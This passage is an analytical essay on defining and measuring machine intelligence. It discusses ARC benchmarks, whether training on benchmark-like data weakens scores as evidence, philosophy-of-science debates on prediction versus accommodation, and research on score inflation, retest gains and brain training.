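*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a different definition on the same kind of complexity, answers that the quantity is standard in its branch of information theory. It adds that people already make rough estimates of this sort, for instance when they notice that an answer only rephrases an earlier one. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't help much with ranking two commercial models, because different rough estimates could easily rank them differently.

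In practice, benchmark makers use workable versions of Chollet's idea. To check that two of its games were different enough, the ARC Prize Foundation asked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. This test can be run because it needs only the programs that people have actually found.

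ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency directly, by counting moves. The score for each level of a game is the number of moves a good first-time human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026), which tested a system on the public games.

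Counting moves measures only a small part of what the formula includes. A model can reason at any length between moves without penalty, and the count excludes anything it learned before the game began. If one model had practised on a million similar games and another on none, they would get the same score for the same number of moves. The foundation has to deal with that difference separately, through secrecy and its leaderboard rules.

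Chollet acknowledged similar gaps in the first edition in his 2019 paper. He had not measured how much harder it was to generalize to the test puzzles than to the training ones, and no one had established that a good ARC score predicted success at anything else. The formula is therefore best read as an account of what a fair comparison would have to control for, and an ARC score as a much cruder measurement inspired by it.

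### What people bring to the test

People's earlier experience also complicates comparisons between them and models. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to play candidate games for ARC-AGI-3, and it describes the final games as solvable by people without any task-specific training. That is true in that the players had never seen the games, but they had spent years handling objects and looking at pictures, and many had presumably played video games. In Chollet's formula, anything relevant from those years counts under *P* or *E*.

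Chollet's answer is to restrict the test to concepts that everybody has. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable objects, and their designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet argued that people are born with very little knowledge and a great ability to learn. If so, people's quick success at a new puzzle can't come mainly from stored solutions.

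This reply counters the idea that people have memorized the answers, but they still have a lot of relevant experience. By the age of four, when children typically have the basic concepts behind ARC, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience with space and objects. The formula adds priors and experience together, so it doesn't matter how much of this knowledge is inborn. But using the formula still requires measuring the total, which nobody has done for a person.

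The accounting for language models is also incomplete. mvakde complains that ARC's leaderboard shows what it costs to have a model answer a puzzle but leaves out the enormous cost of training it. He thinks a developer can make any test familiar to a model with enough training, so he would put large language models on a separate chart from small systems like his own. That would make comparisons among machines fairer, but there would still be no common scale for comparing a model trained on much of the web with a 30-year-old adult.

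### Is general ability more than a wide set of skills?

Other critics question whether efficient learning is what people mean by intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) points to studies in which children learn better than adults. He argues that on Chollet's definition, people would become less intelligent as they grow up, which isn't how anyone uses the word. A defender could accept part of this conclusion, because ARC is meant to test fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, which psychologists have long distinguished from accumulated knowledge.

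Chen's other example is harder to dismiss. One student learns 90% of a subject quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly but overtakes the first near the end. Chollet's formula can rank the two as learners once someone has fixed the level of skill to be reached, but the ranking can change with the level. Two evaluators who set different levels could both apply the formula correctly and still rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

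A system might also be intelligent without being able to learn anything. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical language model whose weights are permanently fixed but which reliably answers correctly within some domain. It counts the model as intelligent in that domain and treats efficiency in Chollet's sense as a separate, important dimension. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, similarly doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

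If learning is only one part of intelligence, general ability might be a wide enough set of skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Hendrycks and colleagues takes this approach. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it tests ten abilities taken from research on human cognition, each worth 10% of the total score. They include mathematics, reading and writing, and visual processing. Two of the ten, reasoning on the spot and storing long-term memories, involve learning, but they count no more than the others.

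*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging scores across abilities lets strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. A system with perfect marks in nine of the ten abilities and zero in long-term memory would score 90%, but it could not remember yesterday's instructions.

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a stronger claim in *Nature* about the breadth of AI models' abilities. They judge machines as people judge one another, by what they can do, using tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the first tier is adequate conversation, and the second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They concluded that leading language models had reached both tiers. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General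 Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that by reasonable standards such systems "are generally intelligent".

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on benchmarks doesn't by itself entail general intelligence, because each benchmark tests specific abilities under controlled conditions. Chollet's distinction helps explain why. Suppose a developer has given a model 10,000 skills, each with its own training data. That range is impressive, but if every skill had to be trained separately, it is little evidence that the model could acquire another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, considers the best defence of Chollet's approach to be that high scores on familiar kinds of task can't establish that a system will cope with an unfamiliar one.

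By the same comparison, the criticism also applies to Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, which consists of one kind of abstract puzzle and may measure only a talent for that kind. He has never said that solving ARC would amount to general intelligence, only that a general intelligence should be able to solve it. Success on ARC therefore supports the broad claim of general intelligence no better than a wide set of skills does, and perhaps less well.

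mvakde goes further and wonders whether general reasoning exists in the first place. Perhaps people are specialized too, and seem general only because they are judged on human tasks. Chollet partly agrees. He describes human intelligence as highly specialized, and wants to compare machines with that standard because no universal one is available.

The two views would differ less if a system's skills were wide enough that almost any new task was a mixture of old ones. Some evidence suggests that a list of abilities can be informative about new tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each one demands. They then estimated the highest level that each of 15 language models could handle on each scale. A model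 that manages only level 2 in an ability will probably fail a question that demands level 4.

These ratings predicted success on individual questions from unfamiliar benchmarks better than the other methods tested. One of the scales rates how unusual a question is, since a model may get a common question right simply because the question was in its training data. The result makes it more plausible that language models have broad abilities and that these can be measured without Chollet's formula. However, it applies to typical existing benchmarks, which consist mostly of tasks that developers already know about.

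### When skill is all the user needs

Most people who use an AI system don't need it to be intelligent in Chollet's sense. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans wants to know how often it is right on scans like its own. How many scans the program needed to learn from matters mainly to the developer.

Definitions based on economic work start from this practical interest. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize calls automating most such work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, also considers what a system can accomplish rather than how.

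Chollet accepts much of this. In comments that Willison copied to his blog in October 2024, he said that systems that work by memorization could be tremendously useful for automating known tasks that match their training data. He objected only to treating that usefulness as a sign that a system could adapt to something new.

The distinction matters to users when their work changes or is uncommon. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and answers can be checked exactly, but that collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. Developers will pay for that in software or mathematics, where the market is large. A small insurer with an unusual claims procedure and 40 past cases can't count on a developer to pay for its field, so it needs a model that can learn the procedure from those cases.

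## Does teaching to the test invalidate a result?

The small insurer with 40 past cases would like to know whether a high benchmark score means that a model will cope with its claims procedure. Many sceptics would advise it to ignore the score if the developer had trained the model for the benchmark. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The developer trained the model on data like the test.
2. Such training raises the score by more than it raises the general ability the test is named for.
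3. People cite the score as evidence of the general ability.
4. So the score does not support the claim that the model has that ability.

### Are the premises true?

Nobody disputes that OpenAI trained o3 on ARC puzzles. With most models, outsiders have to guess what the training data contained, and developers mainly check it for copies of test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares its training tasks with questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, which range from school mathematics to airline customer service. It compares the wording of the tasks, but not the answers or the private scoring criteria. A check like this can catch a reworded test question but could easily miss a new task of the same type with the same kind of grader. Training on such tasks is enough to satisfy the sceptic's first premise.

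The second premise is the crux, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a clear case of it. They compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report mixing test-like material into pretraining. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The lead shrank to less than one point when the researchers stopped listing the four options and instead checked which answer the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question.

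The researchers also tried the reverse, with two benchmarks that normally don't list the answer options. The newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, but they were 11 to 12 points ahead when the researchers listed the options. The questions were the same in both formats, so these models had apparently become better at multiple choice without learning many more facts.

The newer models also led by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The study attributes this lead to practice too, but people also learn mathematics by practising on problems. A GSM8K score can't show how far the learning extends beyond problems like those in the test.

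The third premise is easy to confirm in general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a University of Oxford thesis, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. But not everyone does this, so a critic has to check what each person claimed. Chollet, in his report on o3, denied that the model was a general intelligence, and the sceptic's argument does not apply to someone who says only that o3 is good at ARC puzzles.

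Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because they establish only that the score overstates the ability. A bathroom scale that adds five kilos overstates everybody's weight, but its readings are still evidence of who is heavy. To show that the score is no evidence of the ability, the sceptic would also have to show that a model without the ability would have been just as likely to get the same score.

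### Three separate complaints

When a model has trained on data that resembles a benchmark, critics of its score may mean that the score is false, that it deserves less weight, or that it shows only that the model can do tasks like those in the benchmark. They often switch between these complaints without noticing.

A score is false if it misstates how well the model would do on further questions of the same kind. Contamination can make a score false, but training on a public split can't. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions for a fair estimate that rule out training on the test questions but don't limit practice on other questions.

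*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that benchmarks have not shown general capabilities in language models, treats contamination and invalidity together. One of its main examples is OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct repairs, which lowers them. Both faults are good reasons to stop relying on the benchmark, but they aren't evidence that models can't repair software. Nor do they count against a model that was trained on other repair problems and then scored on a sound test.

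Any score by itself supports only a narrow claim, whether or not the model practised for the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Researchers have treated rising ImageNet scores as progress in classifying images generally. That conclusion needs separate evidence that the improvement extends to other collections of images and that the benchmark's task is a good stand-in for image classification as a whole.

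*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language-model benchmarks, describes some of the evidence that could help show what a benchmark measures. If a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning, its scores should agree with scores on other reasoning tests and agree less with scores on tests of something else.

### How much less a practised score counts

Bayes' rule shows how practice can weaken a score as evidence without making it useless. Suppose that a model either has some general ability or lacks it, and that before the test you think there is a 20% chance it has the ability. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

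| | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high score if the model has the ability | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a high score if it doesn't | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Ratio of the two | 16 | 2 |
| Belief in the ability after a high score | 80% | 33% |
| Belief in the ability after a low score | 5.0% | 4.3% |

A belief of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so a high score without preparation raises them to 16 to 4, or 80%. With preparation, they rise only to 2 to 4, or 33%.

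In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 have the ability. If none of the models has practised, 160 of these 200 get high scores, as do 40 of the other 800, so four in five high scorers have the ability. If all of them have practised, 180 models with the ability and 360 without it get high scores, so only one in three high scorers has it.

A low score is slightly stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability if the model has practised. Of the 800 unpractised models that scored low, 40 (5%) have the ability, compared with 20 of the 460 practised ones (about 4.3%). An unpractised model may have failed because the test was unfamiliar, and practice makes that explanation much less likely.

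Preparation makes a high score weaker evidence here because it multiplies the chance of one by nine for models without the ability, but raises it by only an eighth for models with the ability. A little practice can still make a test more informative, even if a lot makes it less so. Suppose an unfamiliar format keeps most models with the ability from doing well, so that only 30% of them get a high score, against 5% of the rest. The ratio is then 6, and a high score raises your belief that a model has the ability to 60%. If a few practice examples lift the 30% to 80% and don't help the other models, the ratio becomes 16, and a high score raises your belief to 80%.

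Readers also need to know whether a model practised. If you think there is an even chance that it did, regardless of whether it has the ability, the ratio is 0.85 to 0.25, or 3.4, and a high score should raise your belief that it has the ability to 46%. If you wrongly assume that it didn't practise, you will raise your belief to 80% when only 33% is justified. This is the best argument for disclosing the training, which Marcus and others wanted OpenAI to do more clearly.

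Scientists are in a similar position when they report that a theory fits the facts. *State of the field*, an article on why successful predictions matter, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered. People feel that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. The article notes that this reaction makes sense only if data support a theory less when the theory was built to fit them.

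### Can evidence support a theory that was built to fit it?

Philosophers have argued about this since at least the nineteenth century. They say a theory accommodates a fact if someone designed it to fit that fact, and otherwise predicts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

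At first, philosophers who favoured prediction usually meant that the fact had to be unknown when the theory appeared. In the 1970s, Elie Zahar and John Worrall asked instead whether the fact had been used to construct the theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet it seems to be excellent evidence for the theory. Zahar argued that this was because Einstein had not used the oddity to build it. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel. Worrall defended the idea for decades, and in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he again denied that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

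One of Worrall's examples is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light. An experimenter can shine the lamp through two slits, measure the pattern of light and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from it. With that wavelength filled in, the theory is bound to fit those bands. In Worrall's view, the bands support this version of the theory only if there is independent reason to think that light is a wave. But if this version also correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that supports the wave theory itself.

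Colin Howson used a simple case to refute philosophers who went further and claimed that a theory gets no support from facts used to build it. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that a certain share are black, and concludes that about the same share of all the tickets are black. The draws are the only basis for the conclusion, and they support it very well.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks the disputants were really concerned with how demanding a test is. *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) gives an example from her own life. Someone had dented her 1976 Camaro. She searched nearby for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had its driver back up to her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Although she had used the dent to find the suspect, it was still good evidence against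 him, because a perfect match would have been very unlikely if he were innocent.

Mayo counts evidence for a claim as good only if it fits the claim and would probably not fit so well if the claim were false. She calls a test that meets this standard severe. Her earlier chapter "Severe Tests and Novel Evidence" (Mayo, 1996) stresses that new evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test.

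In the Bayesian example, a model without the ability has a 5% chance of a high score if it hasn't practised, so the test is fairly severe. Practice raises that chance to 45%, so the test is no longer severe. Mayo would probably say that passing it is then not good evidence of the ability, while a Bayesian would call it weak evidence and raise the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to 33%. Mayo (2025) discusses a wider dispute between Bayesians and other statisticians over whether a method's error rates should still matter once the results are in. That dispute makes little difference here, because both sides care how likely a model without the ability is to get a high score, and practice changes that.

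Two other accounts explain why prediction might matter even if it isn't valuable in itself. Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. When a theory fits a fact it wasn't designed to fit, that suggests the theorist's methods are well aimed at the truth, but a fit the theorist designed is little evidence about those methods.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober focus on overfitting. Data usually contain errors, and a theory that fits the data too closely also fits the errors. They imagine two scientists with the same data: Annie, who builds her theory to fit all of it, and Penny, who builds hers on the first part and correctly predicts the rest. Penny's success suggests that she didn't overfit. But if both end up with the same theory, or if other people can compare the two theories for accuracy and simplicity, it doesn't matter how either scientist arrived at hers.

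According to *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025), most philosophers now hold a similarly moderate view and treat successful prediction as a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method. But Dellsén adds that a researcher who badly wants a prediction to come true may be tempted to falsify the data, while nobody can have faked data to fit a theory that didn't exist yet. Benchmarks older than the model have a comparable advantage. Chollet published the first ARC puzzles five years before o3, so he can't have designed them to suit it. A company that announces good results on its own new test could have designed the test to suit its model.

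### Where the comparison with training data holds

A language model's weights are like the unknown wavelength in Worrall's example, because the network's design doesn't specify their values and training data determine them. If a developer trained a model on 300 puzzles and then tested it on the same 300, a high score would be as unimpressive as the completed theory's fit to the original bands of light.

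For the narrow claim, the comparison fails because the test is held out. As long as ARC Prize's hidden puzzles stayed out of o3's training, they are use-novel. Mayo explicitly says her discussion of double use doesn't cover cases where someone builds a hypothesis on one set of data and tests it on another. A developer who trains on a public split is in Penny's position, and good results on the hidden questions are evidence that the model has done more than fit the training examples.

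The comparison also fails because training changes the model being tested, a kind of problem philosophers of science rarely have to deal with. Einstein's theory had no effect on Mercury, but a developer who trains a model on mathematics problems may make it true that the model can do mathematics.

But much of the old suspicion about the broad claim is justified. The hidden ARC puzzles are new, but they use the same format and basic concepts as the published ones. If the experimenter repeated the two-slit measurement with the same lamp, the new bands would also be unused evidence, but everyone would expect them to match the old ones whether or not light is a wave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter standard from Mario Alai, under which evidence must also be improbable in advance and different in kind from the data used to build the theory. Held-out questions from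 the same source as the training questions generally don't meet that standard.

To adapt White's archer example, suppose someone has shot thousands of arrows from 50 metres in still air. They will probably hit a new target at 50 metres. This is a real skill, but it isn't much evidence of how they will shoot at 90 metres in a crosswind. Chollet and colleagues call a similar problem with reasoning models "knowledge-dependent overfitting". These models do well where their training has given them the relevant knowledge.

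A model with only the narrow skill would probably fail a severe test of the broad claim. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea to prediction software. Its hypothesis is that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict, and it designs a test that the algorithm would probably fail if the hypothesis were false.

### The case for practised scores

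If a benchmark's rules allowed the training, the developers didn't cheat, but that doesn't help anyone interpret the score. If the rules allowed developers to train on the test questions themselves, for example, a perfect score would be legitimate but would be no evidence of general skill.

The fact that the training was allowed also doesn't show how much it helped. ARC Prize intended every puzzle in the first edition to be impossible to prepare for, but it now believes practice on similar puzzles has defeated that aim.

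Defenders also say that people practise for tests and nobody concludes that their results are invalid, but how people practise matters too. If a learner driver passes the test after 40 hours of lessons on many kinds of road, the examiner can reasonably expect the learner to manage on an unfamiliar road. The pass would be weaker evidence of that if the learner had spent all 40 hours on the examiner's usual route. The studies of coached pupils discussed next measure the size of such effects.

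There is also more reason to trust the inference for people than for AI models. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for AI evaluations to be based on an explicit theory of capability, argues that the theory behind human testing includes assumptions about behaviour that AI models don't always meet. Models can be very sensitive to small changes in a question, even changes that weren't chosen to cause errors. A teacher who sees a pupil solve a problem about apples can usually assume that the pupil could solve it with pears, but with a model that has to be tested.

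Schools let pupils see past papers so that nobody loses marks over the layout, and a model may need the same help. The example of schools refutes the most extreme sceptics, who think any preparation disqualifies a result. The comparison supports a modest amount of practice, but it is much less convincing as a defence of training on millions of synthetic questions.

Another defence is that the comparison is fair because all competitors train for the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban such training afterwards, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The researchers think forbidding developers to use what they know about a test would be equally futile.

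But their results also show that developers don't all prepare their models to the same extent. Before any adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models. After the researchers gave all three families the same additional practice, none was superior. Equal practice may make the comparison among models fair, but in the Bayesian example, a high score from a model that has practised still raises your belief in its general ability to only 33%.

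The best defence of training on benchmark-like data is that a model which has learned a wide enough range of tasks has learned the skill. We would say that a child who has practised addition with thousands of different numbers has learned to add. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predict the shapes of proteins, which had far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark called CASP. The models had learned from a large number of known protein structures, but this did not invalidate the result, because the claim was that they could predict the structures of other proteins, and CASP tested that.

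In both cases, the test covers nearly all of the ability it is named for. Researchers call this content validity, and when a test has it, the narrow and broad claims are nearly the same. Content validity is much harder to achieve for "reasoning" or "intelligence", because nobody has a list of all the tasks such an ability should cover.

Training on a wide range of tasks can also help with tasks outside that range. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) found that fine-tuning a model on many language tasks written as instructions improved its performance on whole groups of tasks left out of the fine-tuning. It also checked for contamination, and found no tendency for the model to do better on test sets whose examples had appeared more often in its pretraining data.

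In the Bayesian example, this defence concerns the starting belief of 20%. The table assumes that preparation affects only the score. If the training is broad enough to create the ability in many of the models that lacked it, the starting belief should be higher. If you started at 50%, a high score after practice would raise your belief to 67%, even though the ratio is still only 2. So the sceptic can be right that the score is weak evidence even if the defender is right that the model probably has the ability. But the defender's confidence would then rest mainly on what is known about the training rather than on the benchmark score.

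### When each side is right

Teaching to the test does not invalidate a result if the test questions stayed out of the training and the claim is only that the model can answer more questions of the same kind. In that case, the amount of practice is irrelevant. The result can also support a broader claim when the benchmark covers nearly all of the ability in question, or when the practice did little more than make the format familiar.

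Sceptics are right to reject a score as evidence of an ability much wider than the test if a model without that ability could have scored almost as well through practice. They are also right to distrust a ranking when some models were trained on much more benchmark-like data than others. But they would be wrong to conclude that a model lacks the ability, because a poor test of an ability is not evidence against it.

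How a model was trained matters less once there is direct evidence of what it can do on other tasks, just as how Penny and Annie had worked stopped mattering once others could compare their theories. If the model also gets better at tasks that nobody trained it for, a sceptic has little left to object to. Without that improvement, the claim of general skill fails, whatever rules governed the training data.

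If training on the 300 puzzles mainly made o3 familiar with the format, its December 2024 score was strong evidence that it could solve new kinds of problems. The score was much weaker evidence if o3 instead learned habits that work only on ARC puzzles.

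## What coaching does to people's test scores

The phrase "teaching to the test" comes from schools, where researchers have measured the effects of the practice for more than 30 years. As early as 1951, E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardized achievement tests, warned that a widely used test tends to become the real objective of teaching, at the expense of whatever it leaves out. Little depended on test scores in American schools at the time, but many states have since attached rewards and penalties to them, first for schools and later for individual teachers.

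### How scores can rise faster than learning

Education researchers use the term score inflation when test scores rise by more than the learning they are meant to measure. Daniel Koretz of the Harvard Graduate School of Education has studied the problem since the 1980s. His *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015) explains it by looking at how teachers respond to pressure for higher scores. Some spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, as supporters of testing hope, and scores rise because pupils have learned more. Others cheat. Koretz concentrates on two responses between these extremes, which he calls reallocation and coaching.

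Reallocation means moving teaching time towards the material on the test. This can be an improvement if that material is more important. But a test samples only a small part of its subject, and the extra time may come from other parts that matter too. Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics and the test covers four of them. A class that knows half of each topic will score 50%. The teacher then concentrates on the four tested topics, and the pupils end up knowing 80% of those but only 40% of the other six. Their score rises to 80%, but their knowledge of the whole course rises only to 56%.

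The new score is accurate for the four topics but not for all ten. Matching the test more closely to the curriculum doesn't necessarily help, because all four topics were already in the curriculum. In a 2008 interview with Education Week, Koretz said the belief that such alignment cures score inflation is one of the most common misconceptions about testing. Lorrie Shepard, who has worked with him, describes a similar effect in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology). When schools tested only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding kinds of thinking.

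Coaching focuses on narrow details of the test, such as the layout of the questions or the scoring rules. Koretz gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem, which relates the three sides of a right-angled triangle. A test may use triangles whose sides are all whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorizing the most common of these combinations. A pupil who does so can fill in the missing side without understanding the theorem, but will be stuck if the two short sides are 2 and 3. The score then overstates the pupil's knowledge of even the one topic that the question covers.

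Koretz makes a rare exception for formats so unusual that they would hold back pupils who know the subject.

### The audit test

Researchers estimate score inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared the pupils for. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both tests, but if they have mainly learned to handle the first test, most of their gain won't appear on the second.

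Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, reported the first study to identify score inflation. It took place in a large, poor urban school district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. Until 1986 the district gave third graders a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C, and then it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

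The table shows the median school's mathematics result in grade equivalents. The national average for the spring of third grade is 3.7, and each 0.1 represents about a month of school.

| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, which the researchers brought back | 3.8 |

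Scores dropped in 1987 partly because the publisher scored the new test against tougher national norms. After that, the district's own figures showed three years of progress. Yet pupils in 1990 did about four months worse on Test C than pupils had done in 1986, most likely because teachers were preparing pupils for Test C in 1986 and for Test B in 1990.

About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, which allows a cleaner comparison. Their median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and, after an adjustment for the different norms, at the 51st on Test C.

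Critics of audit tests argue that pupils don't try as hard when the result doesn't count. Koretz and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave 136 pupils another version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the district's own testing. The median pupil was at the 78th percentile both times, although the second test, like an audit test, had no consequences. Practice on the first version might have made up for some loss of effort, but it is unlikely to have hidden a loss of 16 percentile points.

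In the same check, pupils could answer new questions of the Test B kind, so teachers had not simply drilled the exact questions. The narrow claim about pupils' scores was therefore true, but pupils did much worse on another publisher's questions about the same subject.

Test C might still have been a poorer match for what the district taught, so the researchers wrote a new test that covered the same content as Test B but used other kinds of question, including some without answer options. They also gave it in two other districts to find equivalent scores on the two tests, so that they would not mistake a difference in difficulty for score inflation. Based on those equivalent scores, 707 pupils in the original district scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the new test than they had on Test B.

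The evidence was weaker in reading. The gap on the specially written test was only 7 percentile points, and pupils did almost as well on Test C as on Test B. Results also varied a great deal between schools. In mathematics, one school scored more than three years lower on Test C, while five scored slightly higher.

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the case for score inflation relies heavily on one experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality because taking part was politically risky. Another district had withdrawn a few weeks before the researchers were due to test its pupils. Phelps is right that outsiders can't check or repeat such a study, and one district would be a poor basis for a general conclusion.

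In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalized schools according to changes in their scores on a state test. Samples of the state's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no consequences for schools. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared results on the two tests in 1998. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to move an average pupil to about the 77th percentile of the original group. NAEP reading scores had hardly changed. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains were roughly four times as large on the state test.

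ASCD's *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Student Motivation and Learning* (2003) reports that high-stakes testing had not increased learning at all, according to four independent measures. That is a stronger claim than saying that scores are inflated, and Kentucky's results fit it better in reading than in mathematics. In Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, Koretz argues that 25 years of research have shown inflation to be common and often very large. He acknowledges elsewhere that there are few studies, because policymakers usually have no incentive to make them possible. The gap between scores on two tests is also only a rough measure of inflation, since the tests never cover exactly the same material.

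### Practice and general intelligence

Psychologists have asked whether practice on intelligence tests makes people more intelligent. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arranging blocks to match a pattern. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of what the tests have in common. A test's *g* loading is its correlation with this factor.

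People usually score higher the second time they take an intelligence test. If practice raised *g*, they should gain most on the parts with the highest *g* loadings. For example, a rise in *g* that added 4 points to a part with a loading of 0.8 should add 2 points to a part with a loading of 0.4.

*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), a meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues, covered 64 studies in which 26,990 people took a set of intelligence tests twice. After statistical corrections, the correlation between the *g* loading of each part of the tests (how strongly it reflects general intelligence, or *g*) and the score gain on that part was −1.00. People gained most on the parts that had least to do with *g*, the opposite of what a rise in *g* would produce.

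This result is good evidence that people can raise their total score on an intelligence test without becoming more intelligent in general. It does not quite prove that *g* stayed the same, because larger gains in particular skills could hide a small gain in *g*. Taking a test twice is also much less practice than months of coaching.

### Brain training

Companies that sell brain-training games promise benefits well beyond the games. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) describes the reasoning behind these promises. Tests of abilities such as memory and reasoning predict success at school and work, so practising those abilities should make people more successful. However, a test that predicts success among people who have never practised it may predict much less once they have.

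In 2014, more than 70 scientists signed an open letter rejecting the brain-training industry's claims, and 133 scientists and practitioners replied that dozens of randomized trials had shown benefits. Simons and colleagues then reviewed the published studies that leading companies cited as support. They found extensive evidence that people improve at the trained tasks, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related ones or in everyday life. None of the studies followed all the practices that the reviewers considered essential.

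In one of the largest trials, *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Adrian Owen and colleagues asked 11,430 people to train online for at least ten minutes a day, three times a week, for six weeks. The participants improved at every task they practised, but the researchers found no evidence that the gains transferred to other tasks, even closely related ones.

Some kinds of training do seem to produce near transfer. The meta-analysis *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* covers 87 publications on exercises in holding information in mind. Immediately after training, people reliably did better on other memory tasks of this type, but not on less similar measures, including reading comprehension and arithmetic. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* describes a randomized trial with 103 healthy older adults, in which three months of using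 a commercial app improved performance only on the app's own tasks.

Survey results are consistent with the trials, although surveys are weaker evidence. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) analysed the scores of 60,222 people and found no advantage for those who said they did brain training. People worried about their memory may be more likely to take it up, which could hide a benefit.

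A few experiments report far transfer. In *N‐back training and transfer effects revealed by behavioral responses and EEG*, young adults practised spotting when an item matched one they had seen a few steps earlier. After ten sessions they did better on Raven's matrices, visual puzzles that psychologists use to measure reasoning with new problems. But the comparison group did no training, so the trained group may have improved partly because they expected to or felt more involved. Some large trials with older adults have also reported benefits in everyday life. Far transfer from brain training may therefore be possible, but buyers of these games should not expect it.

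### What a year of school adds

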